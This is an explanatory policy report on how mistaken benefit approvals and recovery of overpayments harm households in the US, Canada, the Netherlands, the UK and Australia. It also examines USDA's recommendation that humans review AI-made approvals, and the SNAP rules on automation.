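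Benefits and Work, a campaigning website, describes an English case in which a mother got too much Universal Credit because the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) wrongly treated her disabled son, an apprentice, as a full-time student. She questioned her entitlement at least four times, and each time the DWP told her the award was correct. The judge found that she had taken all reasonable steps to prevent an overpayment and held that the DWP had acted unlawfully in trying to recover it.

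### Harms other than repayment

A wrong approval can also lead a worker to suspect fraud. When a wage match shows the mother earns more than her file shows, the worker may think she hid the income, especially if the software attached her pay stub to someone else's case. If a hearing official agrees, the state bars her from SNAP, for a year if it is her first violation. It can then collect the debt from the rest of the household at 20 percent of the benefit or $20 a month, whichever is more. Her name also goes into a national database that states must check before certifying an applicant.

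In fiscal 2023, hearing officials found an intentional violation in 18,666 SNAP cases and no violation in 3,999, or about 18 percent of the cases they heard. Another 18,855 people waived their right to a hearing and accepted disqualification. The figures don't show how many of these cases began with an agency's mistake, or how many people waived a hearing because they were guilty, were afraid or had no lawyer.

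Politicians can add to the suspicion by treating every payment error as a sign of dishonesty. The CBS News article *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* reports that the administration describes SNAP's payment errors as fraud, waste and abuse. APHSA (2026), the association of state human services agencies, replies that most of these errors are unintentional and some come from the agencies' own systems.

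People approved in the wrong category can miss the chance to meet the conditions that actually apply to them. Under the 2025 law, adults up to age 64 who are subject to SNAP's work requirement can get only three months of benefits in three years unless they work, volunteer or train for at least 80 hours a month. Suppose software wrongly marks a 60-year-old man as exempt, and the state approves him for a year. Nobody tells him to work or record his hours. If the state finds the mistake after nine months, it may claim back the six months of benefits he received beyond the limit. He might have volunteered for the required hours if he had known about them, but he can't make them up afterward.

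A mistaken approval can also disrupt health coverage. If a state wrongly enrolls someone in Medicaid, that person may give up a marketplace plan, since people who qualify for Medicaid generally can't get the premium tax credit. When the state corrects the mistake, they have to find new insurance and perhaps a new doctor, possibly in the middle of treatment.

A mistake in one program can also reduce a benefit from another. SNAP counts cash assistance as income, so if a state approves a family for $100 a month too much in cash assistance, the family's SNAP benefit falls by about $30 a month. After nine months, the family owes $900 in cash assistance and has received $270 less in SNAP. If it stays on SNAP, it gradually gets the $270 back, because SNAP does not count as income any money withheld to repay an unintentional overpayment. If it leaves SNAP before repaying the cash assistance, it loses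 the rest of the $270.

Even a mistaken demand for repayment can do serious damage. Gennetian (2025), in *Government Overpayment Mistakes Have Consequential Human Costs*, describes a relative with an intellectual disability who worked part-time delivering mail. In July 2023 the Social Security Administration billed him for $120,000, covering ten years of benefits, and stopped his payments. His family hired a lawyer and gathered records of his disability going back to his birth. Months later a large sum appeared in his bank account with no letter or explanation.

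The restored payments suggest that he had been entitled to the money all along. Gennetian suspects that an algorithm triggered the bill but gives no evidence. Her relative's family could pay for a lawyer and find the records. Someone without that help might have accepted the debt.

### Which harms are worst

The table ranks the harms by how much damage each can do to one household.

| Harm, from most to least serious | Size | Can the household undo it? | How long can it stay hidden? |
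|---|---|---|---|
| Finding of fraud | A year or more without benefits, plus the debt | Partly, since a reversal clears the record but restores at most 12 months of SNAP | Until the agency investigates, possibly for years |
| Debt that builds up over years | Thousands of dollars, and sometimes far more in Social Security | Only with a waiver or a reduction | Up to six years' worth in SNAP |
| Approval in the wrong category | Several months of benefits or coverage | Rarely, because the person can't go back and meet the right conditions | Often until renewal |
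| Debt found within a year | About $1,000 for a household like the mother's | Only with a waiver or a reduction, though SNAP spreads out the repayments | Months |
| Loss of part of another benefit | Usually a fraction of the original mistake | Often, if the household stays in both programs | Indefinitely, if nobody compares the two cases |

These harms would rank differently on other measures. Approval in the wrong category is the hardest to reverse, while a reduction in another benefit may be the hardest to notice. Repayment is much more common than a finding of fraud. In fiscal 2023, states established about 170,000 agency error claims, more than four times the number of people whom hearing officials found to have committed fraud or who gave up their hearing.

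The size of a debt depends largely on how long the error goes undiscovered. If the state had noticed the misread pay stub after one month, the mother would have owed $120 and repaid it in four months. Each further month that nobody noticed added $120 to her debt and four months to her repayments.

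## What happened when governments paid first and checked later?

When a government deliberately pays first and checks later, debts like the mother's can build up for millions of people at once. Canada did this with its pandemic benefit and the Netherlands with its childcare allowance. The United Kingdom did much the same with its benefit for carers by leaving warnings unread. In all three countries, honest people ended up with large debts. Having a person check the approvals first would have prevented only some of them.

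### Canada's pandemic benefit

In March 2020, Canada created the Canada Emergency Response Benefit (CERB) for people who had lost work because of the pandemic. It paid C$500 a week until early October and cost C$74.8 billion, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Specific COVID-19 Benefits* (2022). Applicants declared that they met the conditions, mainly that they had earned at least C$5,000 in 2019 or in the 12 months before applying and had not quit their jobs.

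The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Emergency Response Benefit* (2021) describes how the two agencies in charge, Employment and Social Development Canada and the Canada Revenue Agency, decided early on to do most of the checking after payment. Software ran a few checks on each application, then approved it, rejected it or sent it to an employee. Auditor General Karen Hogan told members of parliament that the checks covered the applicant's social insurance number and age, according to openparliament.ca. Most people had their money within four days.

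There was a good case for paying fast, because a family that can't pay its rent in April gains little from an accurate decision in July. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada cites government statistics showing that 6.4 percent of Canadians were poor in 2020, and that 11.6 percent would have been without benefit programs. The poorest fifth of families lost an average of $700 in earnings and other private income that year, but their income after taxes and benefits rose by $2,900. However, some people received more than they had earned at work, which discouraged them from going back.

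Human sign-off would have taken an enormous staff. About nine million people applied, according to Western Standard's *CRA chasing $5.2 billion in COVID benefit overpayments from 432,000 Canadians*. If an employee had spent 15 minutes on each person's first application, the work would have taken

9,000,000 × 0.25 hours = 2,250,000 hours

That is four weeks of full-time work for about 15,000 people. They would also have lacked much of the evidence. The government had extended the deadline for 2019 tax returns to June 2020, and it had no up-to-date payroll records like those the United Kingdom and Ireland used to manage their pandemic benefits. Employees would have had to contact applicants to check their recent income.

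The auditors later identified four large groups of overpayments and doubtful payments across all the pandemic benefits for individuals. They confirmed the first two in the table and wanted the agencies to investigate the others.

| Problem | People | Amount | Could an employee have caught it before payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government paid a lump sum in advance, knowing it would have to recover the money | 1.8 million | $3.1 billion | No, because this was how the program worked |
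| The person got more than one benefit for the same period | 711,000 | $1.5 billion | Yes, but a computer match could do it faster |
| The person seemed to have earned less than $5,000 | 627,000 | $8.3 billion | Only by asking for proof of income |
| The person seemed to have earned more than $1,000 during a four-week benefit period | 1.4 million | $3.8 billion | Often not, because the person might earn the money after applying |

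The confirmed overpayments were about 4 percent of the $110 billion Canada paid to individuals, and the doubtful payments were about 11 percent. SNAP's payment error rate is also above 10 percent, even though a worker normally certifies every household. The two programs measure errors differently, and the Canadian auditors could not test every condition. But the comparison gives little reason to think a worker's approval would have prevented most of the errors.

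The agencies did much worse at the checking they had promised to do later. In July 2020, the Canada Revenue Agency began stopping payments to people who seemed to have earned less than $5,000 and asking them for proof. It questioned more than 544,000 people, but the auditors found another 366,000 it had missed. That fall, it identified over a million recipients who seemed to have earned less than the minimum. It wrote to about 440,000 of them to explain the rules instead of immediately stopping payments.

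By 2022, the Canada Revenue Agency planned to verify only about 12 percent of its recipients, and Employment and Social Development Canada about 4 percent. The department had also set targets for payment speed but none for accuracy. These choices hurt recipients as well as taxpayers. An ineligible person whose Canada Emergency Response Benefit payments stopped after eight weeks would have had to repay $4,000, compared with $14,000 after the full 28 weeks.

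### What Canadians still owe

The Canada Revenue Agency started sending recovery letters in 2023, according to meadowlakeNOW's *CRA says it's owed more than $10 billion in COVID-19 benefit payments* (2025). At the end of November 2025, people owed it $10.35 billion in pandemic benefits. Mondaq's *COVID-19 Benefit Repayments Surpass $10 Billion* reports that about 1.4 million people had voluntarily repaid $3.3 billion.

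The government then wrote off $4.5 billion of the remaining debt in the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, up from $26 million the year before (Lord, 2026, *Ottawa wrote off $4.5B in COVID benefit repayments last year*). Its accounts for 2024–25 had listed $12 billion in pandemic benefit debts and already assumed a loss of $10 billion, according to an official note from Employment and Social Development Canada. These write-offs reflect what the government expects to collect, so they do not mean that officials found the recipients eligible.

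Ineligible recipients of Canada's COVID-19 benefits still owed $5.56 billion in September 2026 (Cummings, 2026, *CRA still owed over $5B in COVID-19 benefits sent to ineligible recipients*). According to a Canada Revenue Agency briefing note described by Western Standard, 432,000 people owed an average of more than $12,000. The agency has stopped actively pursuing people with low incomes, which spares them the phone calls, but they may not know whether they still owe the money.

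Mike Wetering, a Vancouver musician, received $38,000 in pandemic aid. Castanet's *Canadians fight back as CRA cracks down on pandemic benefit recipients* reports that about a year and a half later, the agency told him to repay all of it. He had invested in a recording studio before the pandemic, and deducting his business costs brought his income below $5,000. An employee could have found this in 2020 by asking for his accounts. A clear question on the form about income after business costs might also have worked, without delaying anyone else's payment.

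But either check would have left Wetering without the aid that he says saved him from abject poverty. Canada needed a different income rule if it wanted to support people like him. Otherwise, it should have told him within weeks that he didn't qualify, before he had spent $38,000.

By October 2025, more than 3,500 people had gone to the Federal Court over pandemic benefits. Judges had heard 361 cases and dismissed 71 percent of them, which suggests that the agency was usually right about the law. That rate probably makes the agency's decisions look better than they were, because the agency tried to settle cases before a hearing and most people suing it had no lawyer. People who won got only another review by the agency.

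Canadians disagree about whether to keep collecting CERB repayments. Hogan has argued that anyone who received money they were not entitled to should repay it, and that following up every doubtful case is fair to those who followed the rules. Stapleton and Goodman (2026) argue in *Let it be over* that the government should stop collecting from the poorest recipients. They point out that provincial welfare programs had already taken CERB money back from many people by cutting their welfare payments.

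Overall, recovery seems to bring in more than it costs. An incomplete government estimate in 2022 put the cost of collection at $320 million, a tenth of what people have repaid. But most of the repayments came from people who could pay and did so voluntarily. Years of demanding money from people who cannot pay bring the government little, so Stapleton and Goodman have the better argument.

### The Dutch childcare allowance

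The Dutch childcare allowance covers part of what working parents pay for childcare. The benefits office of the tax administration paid it monthly in advance, based on parents' estimates of their income and hours of care, and settled the amount after the year ended. This design makes some debts unavoidable. If a father gets a raise in May, he may have to repay part of the allowance even though his January estimate was honest and the office calculated his payments correctly.

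Those debts would usually have been manageable, but the ruinous ones came from an all-or-nothing rule. Parents had to pay a share of the childcare costs themselves, and for years the office reclaimed the entire allowance from parents who could not prove they had paid their full share.

Suppose childcare cost a mother €12,000 a year, of which the allowance covered €10,800 and her own share was €1,200. If she could prove only €600 of her share, the office could demand the whole €10,800. Under a proportional rule, she would have shown that she paid 95 percent of the total cost (€11,400 of €12,000), so she would keep 95 percent of the allowance and repay

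€10,800 × 0.05 = €540

The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when it ruled that the office could reduce its claims in proportion.

The office's fraud profiling was a separate injustice. A machine learning model scored applications for risk, and employees examined those with the highest scores. The model treated a lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk, which the Dutch data protection authority found discriminatory in 2020. Profiling affected which parents the office investigated, while the all-or-nothing rule determined how much they lost. Even with a fair model, a parent who had lost a receipt could have owed the full €10,800. Proportional recovery would have reduced many foreign parents' debts from thousands of euros to hundreds, but the office would still have singled them out unfairly.

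Tens of thousands of parents suffered in the Netherlands' fight against benefit fraud. An inquiry committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, examined that fight from 1992 to 2021. It concluded that the government, parliament and the courts had all been blind to people and to the law, and that this had crushed people's lives. In a speech presenting the findings, the committee's chair, van Nispen (2024), said the fight against fraud had become a ruthless hunt. In its response, the Dutch government recalled that an earlier cabinet had already called the affair a black page in the country's history. That cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the state has since cancelled debts and paid recognized victims at least €30,000 each.

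Human sign-off in January would have done little for these parents, because no caseworker could have foreseen the raise in May or the receipt lost in December. People, including benefits office employees and judges, later reviewed many of the cases and upheld the full debt because they believed the law required it. A proportional rule would have protected parents far better than another review under the same harsh rule.

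### Unread warnings about British carers

In the United Kingdom, Carer's Allowance goes to people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after a disabled person. They may also have a paid job, but only up to an earnings limit. In 2025–26 the benefit was £83.30 a week and the limit was £196 after tax. A carer who earned £1 more could lose the whole payment, as Wilson, in *Unpaid carers' benefit debts could be written off*, explains. If she stayed £1 over the limit all year, she would earn an extra £52 and owe

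52 × £83.30 = £4,331.60

The government often had the information to prevent this. The tax authority, HMRC, sent the Department for Work and Pensions automatic alerts about carers' earnings, which its staff were supposed to look into. According to Westminster Brief's *Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*, a minister told parliament that staff had checked only about half of the alerts, and apologized. If someone had acted on an alert after four weeks, the carer in the example would have owed £333.

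Carers often could not tell whether they had earned too much. When pay varies, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) may average it over several weeks. A carer who earns £240 one week and £140 the next has an average of £190, which is under the limit, but without averaging she would lose the first week's benefit. The DWP acknowledges in *Unpaid carers impacted by unclear guidance to have debts cancelled* that from April 2015 to September 2025 its guidance on when to average was unclear and did not accurately reflect the law. As a result, some carers repaid money they had never owed.

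By February 2025, the DWP was trying to recover money from nearly 87,000 carers. Liz Sayce, a former charity director, led an official review of the problem. In the foreword to *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*, Sayce (2025) wrote that people had repeatedly reported the overpayments and that the overpayments had led to injustice. Nation.Cymru's *Estimated 25,000 unpaid carers to have debts cut or cancelled* reports that many carers felt officials had treated them as criminals, and that some had quit their jobs. Yet Wilson notes that the National Audit Office, which examines government spending, found proven fraud in only a small number of cases.

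The government accepted 38 of Sayce's 40 recommendations, at least in part, and set aside £75 million. In April 2026, the DWP began reassessing more than 200,000 cases. It expects to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of about 25,000 carers. The reassessment deals with the faulty guidance on averaging, so a carer who was clearly over the limit may still owe the full debt, even if the DWP ignored an alert about her for years. The DWP was still working through the cases in October 2026, when it told carers that most did not need to do anything, according to UK Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026).

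A second person checking the original approval would rarely have helped, because the carer may well have qualified when she applied and taken on extra hours a year later. Human review could have helped then, if the DWP had employed enough people to read the alerts. Sayce has since said the department has dealt with its backlog of earnings data, according to *Government to accept key recommendations of Sayce review on Carer's Allowance*.

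Even with faster checks, the carer would still lose £83.30 for earning £1 too much. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Views sought to transform benefit paid to carers* (2026) announced a consultation on replacing this sudden cutoff with a taper, which reduces the benefit gradually as earnings rise. If the benefit fell by 50 pence for each pound over the limit, a carer who went over by £1 a week would owe £26 after a year, even if nobody read the alerts.

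### False debts in Australia

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, many of the people who received demands owed nothing. Software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. A student might have earned A$13,000 from July to December, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the next six months, correctly reporting no income. The software would assume that she had earned A$500 in every fortnight of the year, and the government would demand money back unless she could prove otherwise. The government conceded in 2019 that averaging alone could not establish a debt, and it later refunded or cancelled the debts of more than 400,000 people. Michigan's MiDAS system also wrongly accused unemployment claimants of fraud. The student's approval was correct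 and the later adverse action was wrong, so an employee who compared her payslips with the dates of her claim could have stopped the demand before it went out. For a Canadian who really had earned less than $5,000, the same check would only have confirmed the debt.

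## Why should a human answer for an approval?

USDA recommended human review for some approvals as well as for denials. It made the recommendation in one sentence of a footnote, with one example, and did not explain its reasons. Checking approvals in advance, however, would have prevented only some of the debts in Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

### What USDA recommended

In its 2024 framework, USDA advised the state, local and tribal agencies that run its 16 nutrition programs not to let AI directly make adverse decisions, such as denying, reducing or ending benefits or imposing penalties. AI may inform these decisions, but a person with suitable training and the authority to change the result should validate each recommendation and be accountable for the action.

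USDA added that monitoring a batch process is not enough. Suppose software assesses 500 applications overnight, and in the morning an administrator confirms that it processed all of them. She knows the program ran, but not whether it assessed any of the households correctly.

Footnote 17 extends this advice to favorable decisions that "would result in harms if there is an error." USDA wanted a person to check and answer for these decisions too. Its example is a finding that someone is eligible for benefits they would have to repay if the agency granted them by mistake. The mother who got $420 a month instead of $300 because her pay stub was misread is such a case.

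USDA probably meant the footnote to require the same kind of review as the text above it, because it attached the footnote to its sentence about validating each recommendation and wrote that a human should "also" review these decisions. But the footnote doesn't repeat that the reviewer should have training and authority, or that someone should validate every recommendation, so a state could argue that checking a sample of approvals is enough.

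USDA did not extend its other safeguards to approvals. It told agencies to explain adverse actions, including procedural denials, in plain terms and to offer appeals. Under the framework, the mother would get a reviewer but no explanation of how the state arrived at $420.

Like the rest of the framework, the recommendation covers only AI. If a programmer enters the wrong deduction in a rules-based benefit calculator, thousands of households may get too much, and footnote 17 does not apply to them. Their debts would be just as large as if the error had come from a machine learning model, so the argument for reviewing approvals applies whatever the type of software.

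### The framework's standing since 2025

States never had to follow the framework. USDA presented it as recommendations, as APHSA's *AI Powered SNAP Modernization* (2024) also notes, and said regulations or guidance for each program would come later.

USDA was responding to Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which called for guidance on matters such as access to benefits, audits and appeals to a human reviewer. The passage USDA quotes from the order doesn't mention reviewing approvals, so USDA seems to have added that idea itself.

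President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Three days later, in *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy of strengthening American dominance in AI. Neither of his orders mentions the USDA framework. The revocation alone did not settle what would happen to existing agency actions, as the research institute Brookings explains in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025).

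The framework may therefore have outlasted the order, but it carries little weight. According to USDA's *Guidance Documents*, its online portal for guidance in effect, guidance lacks the force of law unless a statute or contract provides otherwise. USDA may not rely on guidance that is missing from the portal, except to establish historical facts. The Food and Nutrition Service's February 2025 memo on SNAP automation requires states to get approval before they use AI, but it does not mention the framework.

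USDA had also borrowed its main definitions from a memo by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are run. In April 2025, OMB replaced that memo with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memo binds federal agencies such as the Social Security Administration, but not a state's SNAP office. OMB presumes that AI is "high-impact" when it is a principal basis for approving or denying requests for critical federal benefits. Agencies must then provide suitable human oversight and accountability. On appeals, however, OMB refers only to "negative impacts," which a person just approved for too much money has not yet experienced.

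A state today has no duty to follow footnote 17, so its reason to do so depends on how good the argument is.

### The argument, step by step

USDA's recommendation makes sense if four things are true:

1. A mistaken approval would foreseeably harm the person who receives it.
2. That person has little reason to look for the mistake and little ability to find it.
3. A qualified reviewer would catch enough mistakes to justify the work.
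4. Someone with the authority to change the decision must answer for the result.

The harm is foreseeable because, under SNAP's rules, a state that approves the mother for too much must claim the money back if it discovers the mistake.

The state may never discover the mistake, though, since most SNAP overpayments probably never become debts. Suppose the state finds and claims back one in ten overpayments like the mother's, each worth $1,080. Nine in ten overpaid families then keep $1,080 in extra food benefits and one has to repay it, so the average family ends up $972 better off. This counts against the claim that wrong approvals harm the people who get them.

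Whatever the average, the tenth family has to repay the full amount out of its food budget and may face a fraud investigation. Nobody asked these families whether they wanted to take that risk. An agency also can't defend a careless approval by saying it will probably never notice the mistake. Most wrong approvals never lead to this harm, but it is a real and serious risk for a minority of families.

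Recipients also seldom find these mistakes, and agencies are partly to blame. If the mother earned $1,500 a month before deductions and her approval notice showed the state had counted $1,000, she could see at once that $500 was missing. A notice showing only her net income would help much less, because she would have to work through the deductions to check it. Printing her income before deductions costs almost nothing compared with a worker's time.

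A better notice wouldn't protect everyone. Some people can't understand it, and some who notice the mistake won't report it, because doing so would lower their benefit now to avoid a debt that may never come. Others will report the mistake without getting it corrected, like the English mother who kept questioning her Universal Credit award. She needed someone at the agency to review her case properly.

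Experiments and audits can measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, but no reviewer can catch a mistake that doesn't show in the file. A worker who opens the mother's pay stub can see that the income in the system is wrong, but nobody could have foreseen that a British carer would work extra hours.

USDA seems to have understood that review can become what it called a "rubber stamp." It advised agencies to observe their staff under real conditions. If employees accept the software's results without proper scrutiny, the agency should stop using the AI until it has redesigned the process and retrained them. USDA also warned agencies not to substitute human oversight for fixing the cause of errors.

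Suppose, for example, that software misreads the pay stubs from one payroll company, so that 200 of 10,000 approvals are too high. If reviewers catch 60 percent of these mistakes, they save 120 households from a possible debt, but the other 80 still get a wrong approval that a person has signed. Correcting the software would protect all 200 and anyone who later submits a stub from that company. Reviewers would still be useful because somebody has to notice the pattern first. USDA wanted reviewers to be able to report patterns of errors for further investigation.

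### Does this leave anything to automate?

Footnote 17 covers nearly every approval in a program where people must repay money they received because of the agency's mistakes. It applies whenever an error would cause harm, regardless of how likely the error is or how much money is involved.

A state is unlikely to miscalculate SNAP benefits for a retired man who lives alone and whose only income is his Social Security pension, because it can get the exact amount of the pension from federal records. But if the state overpaid him, he would owe the money, so a human should review his approval. A human should also review his renewal next year and any increase when his rent goes up. If a state has to assign a person to every one of these decisions, it may see little reason to have bought the software. The reviews could also delay food for people whose approvals are correct, even though the first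 aim that Biden's order set for USDA's guidance was to "maximize program access for eligible recipients."

One reply is that the footnote applies to decisions, and most of the work in a benefits office is other tasks. Software could still transcribe the mother's documents, compare her wages with other records, calculate a proposed benefit, draft the notice and direct her phone calls. USDA classed several such uses as low-risk, including tools that point a worker to the right page of the policy manual. In SNAP, a public employee already has to certify each new household. Under the footnote, that same employee would have to check the case properly, with no need for a second employee at that stage. In the mother's case, the employee might spend a minute or two comparing her pay stub with the figure on the screen.

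This reply works well for new applications but is less convincing where no employee now makes a decision, such as when a bot processes a report that nothing has changed. If the footnote applied to the bot, it would require new work on a very large number of cases, most of them correct.

Supporters can also reply that the depth of review should depend on the risk. USDA wrote elsewhere in the framework that it would manage risks in proportion to each use of AI, and that programs could adjust their oversight to their needs. A worker might glance at the retired man's record match and spend longer on a household with irregular pay.

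That is sensible, but accepting it means accepting much of the objection. If risk determines the amount of review, the safest approvals may need no individual check before payment. The footnote is persuasive for approvals where a mistake is reasonably likely and would cost the household a lot. Read literally, though, it covers many others, and a state that followed it would have its employees spend much of their time on people like the retired man.

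### Forgiving the debt instead

Another objection is that a wrong approval can do harm, but the repayment rule is to blame. If the government didn't collect overpayments it caused, the mother would owe nothing, and nobody would need to review her approval to protect her from a debt.

In fiscal 2023, states established new SNAP claims for agency errors worth about $99 million. Forgiving all of them would have cost at most that much, and probably less, because states don't collect every claim. To compare this with the cost of reviewers, suppose a careful check takes ten minutes and an hour of a worker's time costs $48, so each check costs $8. The same $99 million would pay for

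$99,000,000 ÷ $8 = about 12.4 million checks

A check also saves the government money when it prevents an overpayment. Preventing one mistake like the mother's saves $1,080, the price of 135 checks, so review pays for itself if it stops at least one such mistake in every 135 approvals. A worker already certifies SNAP households, so the mistakes behind the program's error rate of more than 10 percent either got past that worker or arose later. To be worth its cost, an extra check has to find mistakes the worker missed.

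Even if these assumptions are wrong, forgiveness has the advantage of still working when the reviewer fails. If a tired employee overlooks the misread stub, the mother keeps the $1,080. The agency bears the loss, since it made the mistake and can act to prevent the next one.

If people have to ask for an overpayment to be forgiven, few will succeed, as with Universal Credit waivers. The British rule for housing benefit is a better model because it protects honest claimants by law, not at an official's discretion. It also excludes anyone who could reasonably have noticed the mistake, so it doesn't reward people who see an obvious error and say nothing.

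Even a generous rule on forgiving debts would not remedy every harm. The mother's benefit would still drop from $420 to $300 a month when the state corrected it, after she had budgeted for the higher amount. Forgiving a debt also can't give a 60-year-old man back the months in which he could have met the work requirement, or restore a health plan that someone gave up because the state wrongly enrolled them in Medicaid.

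Forgiveness could also make disputes over blame more bitter. States already have a financial reason to blame the household, and that reason would be stronger if they had to absorb the cost of agency errors. If the federal government absorbed it instead, a careless state would lose nothing. It is probably better to charge the state and preserve evidence of whose mistake it was, such as the dated image of the mother's pay stub.

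Officials would also need a change in the rules before they could base relief on who was at fault, because the current SNAP regulation makes it depend on ability to pay.

On balance, forgiveness protects better against the debt itself, while review protects better against the other harms and against wasting public money. Forgiveness would also reduce the need for review. USDA's example in footnote 17 is a benefit that a person must repay if the agency granted it by mistake. If honest recipients no longer had to repay what the agency granted by mistake, that example would no longer apply, and the retired man's approval would give little cause for concern. A state could then reserve its reviewers for approvals that can do harm in other ways, such as a wrong exemption from the work requirement. This would remove much of the objection that the footnote covers too much.

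### Reviewing a decision and answering for it

USDA asked for a human to "review and take accountability," but an agency can have either one without the other. Reviewing a decision means examining the case and judging whether the result is right, while being accountable for it means having to explain it afterward and correct it if it was wrong. The table shows how the mother's case could have one without the other.

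| Arrangement | Does a person check her case? | Who answers for the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| A worker compares her pay stub with the system and certifies her | Yes | The worker and the state |
| A worker certifies a list of households without opening their files | No | The state, and the worker on paper |
| A contractor checks her pay stub but can't change the result | Yes | The state, though the person who saw the mistake could not correct it |
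| Software approves her, and an official is responsible for the software | Only if the official arranges it | The official |

Holding a worker accountable for a decision is unfair if she had no real chance to get it right. An employee who must sign 160 approvals in an eight-hour day has three minutes for each. If she overlooks the misread stub, her name is on the mistake, while the managers who set her workload and bought the software may escape blame. USDA's conditions on reviewers' authority and workload partly guard against this. An agency that doesn't meet them is using the employee's signature to shift responsibility onto her.

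USDA also did not say what should happen when the person who took accountability turns out to be wrong. In SNAP, the worker might explain the mistake and apologize, and the state might retrain her. The worker would have answered to her supervisor, and the state to the federal government, but the mother would still owe $1,080. From the mother's point of view, an agency that takes responsibility for its mistake should bear at least some of the cost. This is another reason to combine human sign-off with debt forgiveness.

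### When the law treats a computer's decision as an official's

Some countries have statutes that let a computer make benefit decisions and that assign responsibility. In the United Kingdom, the Secretary of State has the legal power to decide social security claims, and civil servants normally exercise it. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, *Use of computers*, also allows decisions by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible." Where a private contractor may make a decision, the contractor's computer may make it too.

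The section applies to both approvals and refusals. It makes the officer responsible for the computer's operation rather than for examining each case, so an officer could satisfy that wording without seeing any of the claims the computer decides.

Australia has a similar law. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the Secretary, the head of the department, arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the Secretary's own.

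If Parliament gives a power to an official and a computer uses it, someone could argue that nobody has made a valid decision. That would put a claimant's award in doubt and leave a rejected claimant unsure what to appeal against. These laws attribute the computer's decision to the official, which makes it legally effective and stops the department from blaming the computer.

These provisions do not permit every use of software. Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits*, an article in a magazine for barristers, notes that Parliament passed the British section long before large language models were widely used. It argues that a lack of human oversight could still amount to unlawful delegation of authority or fettering of discretion. Fettering means that officials who are supposed to use their judgment bind themselves to a fixed rule instead. The delegation argument seems weak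 for a simple calculation, since the section expressly allows a computer to make decisions. The fettering argument is stronger when an official has a real choice to make, such as whether to waive a debt because of hardship.

Attributing a decision to a person or agency that did not review it still gives people a form of accountability, because they know whom to appeal against or sue. In the Robodebt case, the Australian government could not disown the demands its software had produced, and it eventually refunded or cancelled many of the debts. But although it was legally responsible for the demands, it had not checked them before sending them, and many people spent years fighting debts they did not owe.

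Attribution is even weaker for approvals, because it depends on someone complaining. Unlike a person who gets a false demand, the mother with the misread stub has no reason to challenge her $420, so an official could be legally responsible for thousands of approvals like hers and never have to explain one. By the time she objects, she is disputing a debt, and proving the official was at fault will not cancel it.

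An official responsible for the software can still be accountable for its approvals if the job includes looking for mistakes that nobody reports. The official could have staff compare a random sample of pay stubs with the recorded income each month, and could publish the error rate. The official could also have the power to switch the software off. After finding one misread stub, the official could search for every other household with a stub from the same payroll company. A caseworker who signs approvals one at a time is badly placed to do that, because she may see only one or two of the affected households and assume each error is isolated.

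## Which decisions do US agencies let software make?

US agencies mostly let software act alone when the rules leave nothing to judge and the data look certain. Whether the result favors the recipient matters less. In SNAP, a bot can send the notice that ends benefits after a recipient dies, but a worker has to handle renewals. In Medicaid, software can renew a person's coverage, but if its data check fails, the agency has to write to that person before ending coverage.

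### Who may certify a SNAP household

SNAP's main limit on automation is a staffing rule. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) traces such rules to the 1930s, when states were slow to pay the first unemployment benefits and some had filled their offices with political appointees. In 1939, Congress began requiring states to hire on merit for programs under the Social Security Act. SNAP got its own rule in 1977, which is narrower than the rule for unemployment insurance because it covers only the staff who certify households.

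USDA's *Use of Nonmerit Personnel in SNAP Administration* (2024) lists the work that only merit personnel may do. They interview applicants, determine eligibility, handle appeals and complaints about specific cases, and act on any reported change that could affect a benefit. Contractors and temporary staff may scan documents or run a data match, but they may not enter anything in a field that could affect the benefit amount. USDA set these limits after states used contractors for parts of certification. Many workers handled each case, and many of the contractors didn't know the program well enough. The federal government lost money, and many applicants suffered.

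The rule was written for people, and officials have had trouble applying it to bots. A study that USDA commissioned on bots in SNAP concluded that a merit worker must make the final decision on every case. On this reading, a bot may "stage the case" for a worker but can't authorize, deny or change a benefit. Ho and colleagues point out that the regulation doesn't contain the words "final decision."

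USDA lets software do some things that it forbids temporary staff to do. A temp may help someone fill in a SNAP application but may not register it in the eligibility system. New Mexico's bot may register it if the applicant already has a record there. USDA's explanation is that bots do work that a state's eligibility system or its nonmerit staff could already do. The difference is defensible, since a bot follows the same steps every time and a temp may not. However, a mistake in the bot's instructions affects every application it registers, while a temp's mistake affects only one.

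### Notice, approval or a waiver

USDA's memo of February 24, 2025, on automation in SNAP sorts software into three tiers, which determine what a state must do before using it.

The first tier covers bots that follow fixed rules and virtual agents that answer calls, including all the state examples in the memo. For this tier, the state only has to notify USDA of a "major change" at least 120 days in advance. USDA acknowledges the notice but doesn't have to approve the change. If the change turns out to break the rules, USDA can make the state reverse it and can withhold federal money.

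The second tier, which requires USDA's approval, covers AI and any other automation that the memo doesn't list, including software that flags a case for more checks than usual. The state must explain how it will limit bias and how the software will affect access to SNAP, privacy, security and the duties of merit personnel. It must also describe how it will monitor accuracy and how it could reconstruct what the software did in a case if someone appeals. Because that last requirement concerns appeals, it would not help the mother with the misread pay stub until the state sent her a bill.

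The third tier covers software that would do something the rules don't allow. The state needs a waiver if the software would depart from the regulations, or a demonstration project if it would conflict with the SNAP statute. A demonstration project requires a thorough evaluation and must not add to the federal government's costs. A state that wanted software to certify new households without a worker would presumably need a demonstration project, because the statute reserves certification for merit personnel.

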